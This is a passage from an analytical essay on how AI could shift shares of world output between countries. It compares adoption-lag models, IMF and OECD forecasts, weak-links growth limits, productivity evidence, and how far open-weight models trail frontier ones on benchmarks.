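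Countries that fall behind in this model still get richer. The 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China now produce about $4,200 each per year. By the model's equations, after 25 years they would produce about $22,000 each per year with the lag, $108,000 without the lag, and under $8,000 if AI had never arrived.

Coefficient Giving estimates that each year of faster adoption is worth about $42.6 trillion in extra income, discounted at 4% a year. That is more than a third of annual world output. The whole ten-year lag costs about $1.25 quadrillion.

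These calculations depend heavily on the 18% growth rate, which Latham-Proença took from simulations by Korinek and Suh (2024). In those simulations, a fully automated economy invests 56% of its output. If a country invested 25% of its output and lost 5% of its machines to wear each year, each dollar of machines would have to produce 92 cents of output a year for the economy to grow at 18%. He calls the central result "too fragile for a literal bet", but thinks the basic arithmetic is harder to dismiss.

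### Why poor countries would automate later

Cheap labour is one of the main reasons some countries adopt late. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000 a year. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, it would replace a worker who costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000 a year.

The robot becomes worth buying in Lilongwe only when its price has fallen far enough. In the model, the lag is

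D = (years for machine costs to halve) × log₂(cost disadvantage),

where the cost disadvantage is how much worse the price of machines compares with the price of labour than it does in the leading economies. If machine costs halve every three years, a tenfold disadvantage gives a lag of about ten years.

In the robot example, the disadvantage from wages alone is 65,000/2,000, or 32.5, which gives a lag of 15 years. This probably overstates the effect, because workers in poor countries usually get less done in a day, with worse tools and training. If a worker in Lilongwe did a fifth as much as one in Seattle, one robot would replace five workers in Lilongwe, and the lag would fall to eight years.

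Machines also cost more to finance in poor countries, where interest rates are higher and dollars for imports are scarce. Robots need reliable electricity, internet connections, repair engineers and managers who can reorganise a firm around them. A Chinese car factory that already uses robots can easily add a better one, but Zambia would first have to build a car factory. All of these factors raise the cost disadvantage in the formula.

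The last reason is that poor countries rely more on physical work, which AI is currently worse at than mental work. Law, banking and software make up a large part of the American economy, while Mali depends more on farming and mining. AI can therefore automate more of the American economy at first. The formula omits this difference because it uses the same mix of tasks for every country.

Latham-Proença bases the central value of ten years on past adoption lags of six to eight years for digital technologies, plus a few years because poor countries also use new technologies less intensively. Past lags may be a poor guide if AI brings far larger profits than phones or computers did. High profits would speed up adoption where firms are merely reluctant to invest, but would do less where the power supply is unreliable or where richer buyers outbid others for the available machines.

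In the model, a faster takeoff also shortens the lag, which limits the damage to late adopters. If machine costs fell twice as fast, automation would take half as long in the leading economies and the lag would halve to five years, so the final gap would be 2.2-fold instead of fivefold. A very fast takeoff with a long lag would require an obstacle that cheaper machines can't overcome, such as a shortage of power stations.

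### Countries that never complete the curve

Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the AGI Growth Atlas, objected in response to a draft of the essay that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. Large parts of the world still lack reliable electricity and make little productive use of computers, decades after both became ordinary elsewhere. In his view, adoption has usually remained incomplete, so it is optimistic to assume that late adopters will follow the full adoption curve only ten years behind.

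Latham-Proença agreed that his assumption is probably too optimistic. Weak infrastructure, conflict or poor institutions could leave a country with less automation or slower growth even in the long run. He kept the simpler assumption because these long-run limits on poor countries would only strengthen his case for helping them catch up.

If a poor country automates late but fully, its output gap with the leading economies eventually stops widening. Suppose instead that it only ever automates half of the tasks that people do now. By the model's equations, AI then adds 5.7 percentage points to its growth instead of 16. The leading economies keep outgrowing it by about ten points a year, so the gap doubles roughly every seven years for as long as their growth lasts.

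Other IMF work is less pessimistic. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models early and late adopters and finds that the divergence would be temporary, though it could last a long time. Whether poor countries eventually catch up therefore depends on what stops them from using AI now and whether that obstacle goes away as they grow richer.

### Capital that flows to rich countries

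Coefficient Giving's model leaves out trade and investment between countries. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a 2020 IMF working paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues, includes both. Its model has an advanced and a developing region, which both use workers, ordinary capital and "robots", which include AI software. The regions differ only in their general level of productivity, and output per person is 15 times as high in the advanced one.

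Higher productivity means higher wages, and higher wages make robots more attractive. In the model,

robots per worker in the advanced region / robots per worker in the developing region = (wage ratio)^σ,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers. If wages are ten times as high, the advanced region uses ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3.

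Alonso and colleagues then doubled the productivity of robots everywhere. When σ is 1, both regions gain equally, because robots account for the same share of income in each. When σ is 3, output in the advanced region rises by about 39% and the developing region gains less, because it hardly uses robots to begin with. A single improvement in technology is therefore enough to widen the gap, even if growth doesn't accelerate.

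Data on industrial robots support a value of σ above 1. Across 43 countries in 2010, robot use rose more than proportionally with wages, with a slope of about 1.65, so a country with ten times the wages would have about 45 times as many robots per worker. The correlation is only a rough guide to σ, and factory robots are a narrow proxy for AI. Middle-income countries were also adopting robots quickly, and their share of the world's robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, largely because of China.

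The result is closer to Latham-Proença's than it looks. In the equations of Alonso and colleagues, a tenfold increase in robot productivity offsets wages that are ten times lower, if wages and interest rates stay the same. Their developing region would then rely on robots as heavily as the advanced region did before the increase. If robot productivity doubled every three years, a tenfold increase would take about ten years. On this reasoning, low wages would only delay automation.

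During the transition, however, the developing region's output can fall in absolute terms. Better robots raise the return on investment most in the advanced region, so savers in the developing region invest there. When σ is 3, the developing region's capital stock shrinks for an extended period, and its output and wages fall before recovering.

Savers in the developing region still earn interest on what they invested abroad, and in the long run this income lets the region consume more than it produces. Its share of world output would therefore fall further than its share of world income. Blocking the outflow would prevent most of the fall in output but would also give up almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. That gain may not reach most people, because the poorest have few savings to invest.

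### Losing the advantage of cheap labour

Trade can also hurt poor countries by lowering the price of what they sell. In a second version of Alonso and colleagues' model, robots replace unskilled workers, and the developing region specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled work. Cheaper robots lower the price of these goods, so the region's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) worsen, and its output can fall permanently.

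Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, give a simpler version of the same argument. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α),

where K is capital, including skills, L is unskilled labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. A labour-saving invention raises α.

Suppose that there are two units of capital per worker and that α rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Output per worker rises from 1.23 to 1.32, or by 7%. Labour's income per worker falls from 70% of 1.23 to 60% of 1.32, or by 8%, so a country that owns only labour becomes 8% poorer even though world output has risen.

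With ten units of capital per worker, the same invention raises world output by 26% and the income of the country that owns only labour by 8%. That country's share of world output still falls by a seventh, as in the first case. In this model, labour-saving technology always reduces such a country's share, even when it raises the country's income.

Over time, the higher return on capital leads people to build more of it, which can raise wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers gain in the long run if labour is the only input that can't be expanded. If land or minerals are also scarce, the owners of those resources may take the gains instead. Within a country, the government can tax the winners to compensate the losers, but no institution does this between countries on a comparable scale.

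Countries that export raw materials face a similar risk if AI helps firms use less oil or metal. Latham-Proença expects the opposite for some of them, because building robots and power stations takes a lot of minerals and energy. Both could happen, since an oil exporter and a producer of rare earth metals sell to different buyers.

The largest worry is about the future of export-led growth, in which a poor country uses cheap labour to manufacture goods and sells them abroad. East Asian countries grew rich this way over the past half-century. The profits paid for better machines, and workers and managers learned skills that let them move to more valuable products. Poor countries as a group have been catching up with rich ones since 2000, according to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*.

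If robots can sew shirts more cheaply than people anywhere, low wages will no longer attract factories. Andersen thinks this would make catching up less likely than in the past, because countries would lose the work that used to pay for their first machines. Latham-Proença likewise sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry would become more competitive after AI than it is now. The timing is especially bad for Africa, which would account for more than half of the growth in the world's labour force up to 2030, according to a forecast cited by Alonso and colleagues.

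Korinek and Stiglitz think China has probably moved far enough beyond cheap labour to be among the winners. The formal models are less informative about countries that are only starting out. In Alonso and colleagues' model, some production moves back to the advanced region, but the model includes no learning on the job, so losing factories does no additional damage to later growth. If manufacturing teaches skills that countries can't get in other ways, the model understates the harm.

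Trade has made a technological divide worse before. *Trade, Technology, and the Great Divergence* models the Industrial Revolution and finds that the lagging region increasingly specialised in products that worsened its terms of trade.

The direction of the price effect depends on which workers AI replaces. Alonso and colleagues note in a footnote that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price of goods made with unskilled labour would rise. Current AI is better at office work than at sewing or harvesting, so until robots improve, countries that export physical goods might gain from trade, while those that export office services could lose. Latham-Proença concedes that if AI never automated most physical work, poor countries could specialise in it and his main point would become much less important.

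### The case for leapfrogging

Poor countries sometimes skip a stage of development that rich countries went through. Mobile phones spread in places that had few landlines, and mobile money services let people in Kenya make payments without a bank branch nearby. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2023) reviews research that found mobile money raised incomes and reduced poverty there.

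AI could help in a similar way by replacing scarce expertise. If a Nigerian firm has too few chemical engineers to run a chemical plant, an AI model might supply some of the missing knowledge. AI can also make trade easier. In a study that Andersson Lipcsey cites, better machine translation increased international trade on eBay by 10.9%. Small exporters could gain from better translation and from cheaper help with contracts and customs rules.

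Under the lag formula, if AI advice cut a country's cost disadvantage from tenfold to fivefold, the lag would fall from ten years to seven, and the final income gap from about 5-fold to 3-fold. Late adopters might also catch up if strict rules or strong unions slowed automation in rich countries. Latham-Proença doubts that this would be enough, because competition between the United States, China and Europe discourages strict rules, and because the Gulf states and richer middle-income countries are better placed than late adopters to benefit from such rules.

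Leapfrogging works best where the missing input is information. Mobile money spread because a cheap phone could replace much of what a bank branch does, but an AI model can't replace a power station or a tractor. Even advice may do little for people who can't act on it. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) recommend making AI cheaper to learn and put into practice in countries with weaker skills, rather than only widening access to it. Andersson Lipcsey's review gives examples of leapfrogging, but it found that most research predicted much smaller gains for developing countries than for rich ones.

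### What the lag does to output shares

Latham-Proença compares poor countries with the same countries adopting AI faster, but his results convert easily into shares of world output. The 5.4 billion people in his group produce about $22.7 trillion a year. He puts world output at $110 trillion, so their share is about 21% at market exchange rates, and their odds (the ratio of their output to the rest of the world's) are 22.7/87.3, or 0.26.

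If the leading economies automate on time and the others automate late, the lag divides these odds by the income gap. The table shows the share after the gap has stopped widening and excludes ordinary differences in growth and population.

| Lag | Share of human tasks that AI eventually automates | Income gap from the lag | Late adopters' share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | none | 21% |
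| 5 years | 100% | 2.2-fold | 10% |
| 10 years | 50% | 1.8-fold | 13% |
| 10 years | 75% | 2.7-fold | 9% |
| 10 years | 100% | 5.0-fold | 5% |
| 20 years | 100% | 25-fold | 1% |

In the central scenario, countries with about two thirds of the world's people would produce 5% of its output. If growth in the leading economies rose only to 5% a year, a ten-year lag would produce a 1.35-fold gap, and these countries' share would be 16%. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) use a more conventional IMF model without explosive growth. They estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones, which would shift shares in the same direction but far more slowly.

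Relative to their current shares of world output, the leading economies would gain much less from this than the late adopters would lose. The leaders' combined share would rise from 79% to 95%. If they all grew at the same rate, the American share would rise from about 25% to 30%, and China's from 17% to 20%. Poor countries produce too little of world output, measured at market exchange rates, for their lag to give either the United States or China half of it.

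If growth remained at 18% everywhere after year 25, the late adopters' share would stay at 5%. If AI's boost to growth faded, the late adopters would keep growing fast for ten years after the leaders had slowed, and their share would return to about 21%. They could also catch up while growth stayed high, if that growth came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy. Latham-Proença is wary of counting on this, because in his model the gains come largely from expensive machines.

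## The argument that national shares will change slowly

The late adopters in Latham-Proença's model fall far behind because growth in the leading economies jumps from 2% to 18% a year. If AI raised growth by only half a percentage point, the same ten-year lag would cost a country about 5% of its income instead of four fifths. Many economists expect AI's effect to be much closer to half a point than to 16 points. They reason that an economy needs many kinds of work at once, so making some of it almost free raises output only until the rest becomes the bottleneck.

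### Why the slowest tasks set the pace

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The computer calculates instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Jones calls tasks like this, which hold back the others, "weak links".

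The standard formula for this has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that half of all spending goes to tasks that AI will take over and half to tasks that still need people. Then output is

Y = (½ × M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where M is the output of the machine tasks and H the output of the human tasks, both equal to 1 at the start. If σ is one half, the exponents become −1 and the formula shrinks to

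Y = 1/(½/M + ½/H).

A tenfold increase in M, with H unchanged, raises Y to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. A thousandfold increase raises it to 1.998. Output can at most double, even if the supply of machine tasks becomes unlimited.

As the machine tasks get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them. After the tenfold increase, that share has fallen from 50% to only 9%, so further improvement in these tasks matters very little.

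Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general limit. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table applies this to several cases. The shares for software and mental work are theirs.

| Tasks that become free | Share of spending | Limit if σ = 0.3 | Limit if σ = 0.5 | Limit if σ = 0.75 |
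|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All mental work | 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of everything | 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly everything | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

If σ is 1 or higher, there is no limit. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the substitution between capital and labour, a related but different quantity. The last row shows how much the argument depends on σ.

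The formula also holds the output of the human tasks constant, so it leaves out workers who move to those tasks after AI takes over their old ones. If all these workers moved, along with their equipment, and did the remaining tasks equally well, H would double too, and output in the worked case would rise fourfold instead of twofold. Retraining accountants as nurses takes years, so the twofold limit is the better guide to the next decade and the fourfold limit to the long run.

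American history fits the weak-links account reasonably well. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, but capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at their actual pace, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks, because weak links soon limited the gains from better machines for the old tasks.

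The task shares are the least reliable part of the analysis. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one, and they call the measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of work. If firms automated only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

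### Fifty years of slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. The model therefore has the same growth feedback as the explosive models, but with σ at 0.3. They ran it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

In the slow case, machines keep improving as they have across American business. Growth in output per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If the United States alone gained that 13%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 27%.

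In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need them, growth eventually falls back to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2%. The IMF forecasts 2.3% for the United States in 2026, so the real economy is already behind this path.

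Both cases describe a single economy, so they imply slow changes in national shares only by limiting the differences in growth that AI can cause. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth in the country that benefits most, no country can gain a growth lead of more than half a point from it.

### Machines, permits and care work

If AI and robots could do every essential task, people would no longer be weak links in production, but growth would still need machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats physical capital as a complement to thinking, whether by people or AI systems. Software takes almost no time to copy, so computers and robots become the slowest-growing essential input, and in the long run output grows only as fast as they do.

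This limit is looser than a shortage of people because factories can make more robots, and it is looser in countries that can build faster. Growiec and colleagues themselves think growth is likely to accelerate.

Construction time alone can slow growth substantially. In the earlier example, an economy puts half of its output into new machines and grows at 15% a year. If permits and construction delay every new machine by three years, growth falls to about 10%. If the machines are twice as productive, the same delay cuts growth from 35% to about 19%. The delay therefore reduces growth more in an economy that would otherwise grow faster.

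Regulation can cause delays, as when a new drug must go through years of trials. It can also create a permanent weak link, if the law requires a person to do a task. Neither effect guarantees stable shares, because countries regulate differently. In the example, a country that kept the delay to one year would grow at nearly 13%, while the country with a three-year delay grew at 10%. This gap is smaller than those in the explosive models, but it would still raise a country's share of world output from 25% to more than a third in 20 years.

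Energy is another input that takes time to expand. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion column in The Korea Times by an Oxford researcher, argues that demand from data centres could push up electricity prices and keep inflation and interest rates high. Every other investment would then cost more.

The column also lists work that its author thinks AI will barely touch: care for children and the elderly, construction, hospitality and personal services. Better medicine could increase the need for care if it lengthens lives before there is a good treatment for dementia. Jones and Tonetti add running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. In some of these jobs the customer is paying for a human being, so a more capable robot would not remove the weak link.

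Manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, according to the column, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. With σ at one half, the formula gives a smaller gain, about 11%, because people would not want twice as much law and banking with the same amount of everything else.

### Official estimates

Forecasts from international organisations are about the size that weak links would suggest. The IMF thinks AI could add up to half a percentage point to annual world growth over the medium term, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expects it to add 0.4 to 1.2 points to annual productivity growth in its mostly rich member countries, as Financial Express reported in October 2026.

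The IMF itself treats a half-point rise in global growth as optimistic. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, says growth will rise that much only if AI is "done right", which includes wide access to the technology (The Straits Times, *AI has potential to lift global growth by half a percentage point*). A year earlier, she gave a range of 0.1 to 0.8 points for productivity growth (WAM, *IMF expects AI to be one of potential accelerators of global productivity*, 2025).

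In the most uneven case, one country with 25% of world output gets the extra half point of annual growth and the others get none. After ten years, dt is 0.05 and the country's odds have risen from 0.333 to 0.350, which makes its share 26%. With a lead of 1.2 points, the top of the OECD's range, its share would be a little over 27%.

In practice most countries would gain something. The IMF model of Cerutti and colleagues estimates each region's gain. It starts from an assumed AI boost to productivity and scales it by how many of the region's jobs AI could affect and how ready the region is to use AI, judged by its digital networks, skills, regulation and capacity for innovation. The last column converts their results into changes in output shares.

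| Region | Share of world output | Output gain after ten years, low case | Output gain after ten years, high case | Change in share, high case (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 1.8% | 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 1.6% | 4.7% | +0.1 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 18.2% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 0.0 |
| China | 16.8% | 1.2% | 3.5% | −0.1 |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 7.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% | −0.1 |
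| Other emerging economies, mainly in Asia | 8.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | −0.1 |
| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 0.0 |
| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 0.7% | 2.2% | −0.1 |

The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries, but its share of world output hardly changes. Even if the regions in the last four rows gained nothing, the American share would rise by less than half a percentage point.

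At market exchange rates, the shift could be smaller still. In the model, AI raises productivity more in services that countries don't trade much, such as health care and education, than in the traded sectors as a whole. These services get cheaper in rich countries, and the dollar depreciates in real terms, especially against the currencies of poorer countries. Converting output into a common currency would then erase part of the American gain.

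China's figure is probably the least certain. The model's measure of exposure is based on the kinds of jobs people do, and China has many factory jobs, which count as less exposed. Cerutti and colleagues note that AI could improve China's robots and machines more than this measure implies. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a Bank for International Settlements study, also finds that advanced economies are likely to gain more in the short run, partly because more of their output comes from knowledge-intensive industries.

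The results depend heavily on the assumed productivity gain, and economists' estimates of that gain differ by a factor of about ten. Cerutti and colleagues compare two estimates for the next decade that use the same method. Daron Acemoglu gets a total gain of 0.7%, because he assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 4.6% of tasks and save 27% of the cost of each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 6.8% by assuming 30% of tasks and savings of 40%. Neither estimate allows for AI that does most of the work in the economy.

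### AI as a tool or as a worker

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), an earlier RAND report, shows how much that last assumption matters. It simulates one advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two versions. In "Tool World", AI only makes human researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems also count as workers and researchers, and the economy can add more of them by buying computing power. Each AI system does as much production work as one to ten people.

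| Version | Average growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

The model covers only one country, but its growth rates can be used in the odds formula. If a country with 25% of world output used AI as a tool for 20 years and the others had no AI, its share would rise to about 26%. If it had AI workers while the others had only AI tools, its share would rise to 36% at the median growth rate and 41% at the average one.

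Agent World is intended as an upper bound. Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so there are no weak links, and that the technology is safe and nobody resists it. Even so, the model's median growth rate is far below the 18% of the full-automation scenario. The result depends most on how much computing power an AI worker needs and what share of national output goes to computing, so a shortage of physical capital matters here too.

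Growth also rises abruptly near full automation. When AI systems make up 10% to 50% of the research workforce, growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World. When they make up more than 90%, annual growth is more than 15 percentage points higher than in Tool World by 2045. An economy could therefore grow about as fast as Tool World for a long time and then speed up quickly, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast case.

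### The reply from people who expect rapid growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists see as a serious constraint. Optimists reply that AI will remove them much sooner than economists assume. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's work, Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30% by 2040. The post quotes 13% for Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, so their numbers have risen since the March draft, where they gave just under 10% and warned that the figures might change.

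Jones and Tonetti's own equations show what 30% would take. Once capital's share of income has settled, growth in output per person is roughly

0.5% + 1.43 × (yearly fall in the share of tasks that need people),

where 0.5% is people's own improvement and 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ). By their estimates, that share fell from 28% in 2000 to 19% in 2023, or by about 1.7% a year, which would halve it every 41 years. For growth of 30%, it would have to fall by about 21% a year and halve in less than three and a half years.

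Whether that is plausible depends on whether one considers what AI can do or what firms use it for. Tadepalli's figures for AI research, where AI takes over 60% of the remaining human work about every 131 days, are far above 21% a year, but they cover one field and measure performance in tests. Financial Express reports that the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, sees "a large gap between exposure and actual use" across the economy, with firms making little use of AI in their core work.

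Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and Jones has acknowledged that technologists were right about how AI would develop over the past few years. This record favors the optimists and is a reason to doubt any projection that assumes automation will continue at past rates, as Jones and Tonetti's slow case does. It is weaker evidence about growth, because the technologists' predictions about output have not yet been tested. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted American growth of 10% to 15%, according to The Korea Times. If the American economy grew at 10% a year and the rest of the world at 3%, the American share of world output would pass one half in about 17 years.

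The argument that national shares will change slowly is strongest for the next decade, when firms still have to reorganise and build, and weakest for a world in which machines can do nearly every task. Jones and Tonetti dispute how soon such a world could exist, not that growth could explode in it.

### What productivity data can show so far

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no break from recent levels in American labour productivity (output per hour of work) or total factor productivity (output after allowing for labour and capital). Real interest rates are high but within their historical range. Investors who expected incomes to soar would presumably demand much higher returns before they agreed to save.

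The IMF is slightly more positive about the same economy. WAM's *IMF says AI could transform economic policy, posing new opportunities and risks* (2026) reports that American productivity growth has picked up over several years, perhaps partly because of AI. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because the Stanford test is meant to detect unusually large departures from the past, and a modest improvement can fall within the normal range.

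The IMF also estimates that AI-related investment added half a percentage point to American growth in 2025. That is weak evidence of higher productivity, because a data centre counts towards GDP when a firm builds it, even if nobody ever makes good use of it. Era Dabla-Norris, a senior IMF official, said in October that there was so far "much less" evidence of productivity gains across the whole economy.

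Productivity could still rise later even if the figures are weak now. It can dip after a new technology arrives, because firms spend time and money reorganising before they get more output. Growiec and colleagues give this as one likely reason for AI's disappointing economic effects outside uses such as coding and telemarketing.

Productivity data are also too noisy to confirm the official forecasts, and economists can't yet use them to distinguish the IMF's forecast from no effect at all. Suppose productivity growth typically strays from its average by about one percentage point a year, for reasons unrelated to AI. Statisticians would then need about 16 years of figures to tell a lasting gain of half a point from chance. Explosive growth, such as a jump of five points, would stand out within a year or two.

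Growth rates are even less useful for predicting how far automation will eventually go. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that will always need people for 3% of its tasks grow at almost the same rate for the next 75 years.

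## How fast AI technology spreads between countries

Each of the four views depends on an assumption about how quickly other countries get the leader's technology. Part of the disagreement arises because AI can spread in three senses, at very different speeds:

- Knowledge spreads when engineers in another country learn to build an equally good model.
- Access spreads when people and firms there can use such a model, either over the internet or by downloading it.
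- Productive use spreads when farms, factories and offices there produce more because of it.

A country can be ahead in developing AI and behind in using it. Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Yet Microsoft (2026) ranks the United States only 21st by the share of working-age people who use AI, at 31%. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, at 70%.

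### Two centuries of adoption lags

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) uses data on 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. It finds that the delay between a new technology reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones has become much shorter. For the internet, it was only about six years. But rich and poor countries now differ more in how much they use a technology once they have it. Smartphones were on sale in Africa early, but took about 15 years to reach half the people south of the Sahara.

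The late arrival of new technologies explains a large part of the divergence in incomes between countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in how intensively countries used them explain the divergence in the twentieth. In an earlier version of the study, Comin and Mestieri attributed 80% of the divergence since 1820 to these two patterns. The figure comes from a growth model, and cause and effect may be hard to separate, since poverty also leads countries to use less technology. If AI follows the same pattern, it will arrive almost everywhere within a few years, but some countries will benefit far more from it than others.

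Forethought cites the rapid growth of Japan, South Korea and China after the Second World War as evidence that adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. By 2022, Japan and South Korea had closed most of the gap with the United States in output per person, and China had reached roughly a third of the American level.

Catching up took decades even when the leading country grew slowly. To rise from 10% to 80% of the leader's output per person in 50 years, a country has to grow about four percentage points a year faster than the leader. When the leader grows at 2%, the follower needs 6%, which several East Asian economies achieved. If the leader grew at 18%, the follower would need 22%, a rate no country has sustained.

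In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, across many industries matters more for economic leadership than inventing them. Germany was ahead in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding thinks this was because America trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and used new machine tools in one industry after another. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms made wider use of computers, and Japan never overtook the United States.

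On this theory, a country that is a few months behind in AI models but has better-trained engineers and managers could still gain more from AI. But the theory rests on only a few historical cases, none involving a technology that could improve itself. If AI automates AI research, a lead in invention could grow while other countries are still learning to use last year's models.

### How far behind the followers' models are

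The best evidence on the spread of knowledge comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Chinese companies make many of the best ones. When an open-weight model matches an older closed one, a second developer has learned to build an equally good model, and everyone else can use it.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months.

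*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June, with those of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before. On simulated attacks that take many steps through a company's network, it matched a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had put the lag between open-weight and closed models at six to ten months.

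AISI warned that this narrowing might not last, because two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had made unusually large jumps in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different set of hacking tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers also found Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

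The size of the lag also depends on how one measures it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now, from the forward-looking lag, which is the time the follower will need to become as good as the leader is now.

| Follower | Measure | Backward-looking lag |
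|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index of everyday usefulness (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | ECI (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | ECI (Epoch AI) | 7 months (range 4–14) |

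For Kimi K3, the forward-looking lag is about twice as long. If Moonshot's models keep improving at their past pace, they will match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 months after its launch. If Chinese models as a group follow their past trend, they will match it in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. Both dates depend on an ECI score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 estimated from Anthropic's own version of the index.

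Epoch's data show the same difference. In early 2026, open-weight models were on average eight ECI points behind. Moonshot improves by about 14 points a year, so it would need about seven months, not four, to gain eight points. The forward-looking lag is the better measure of how long a leader has before others can do what it does.

The published figures may also be too low because developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of this difference could be an artefact, since people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models less well than the models' developers do.

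### How followers keep up with fewer chips

A lag of a few months is short, given how little computing power the followers have. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). Ho considers how a lab could make up for a tenfold shortage.

He doubts that poorer labs invent better methods any faster than rich ones. Rich labs can pay for the best researchers, have more chips for experiments, and have produced many of the most important inventions.

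Copying ideas does more to help trailing labs catch up. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several labs built their own within months. Once competitors know that something is possible, they know where to put their effort. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and rich labs can also copy from poor ones.

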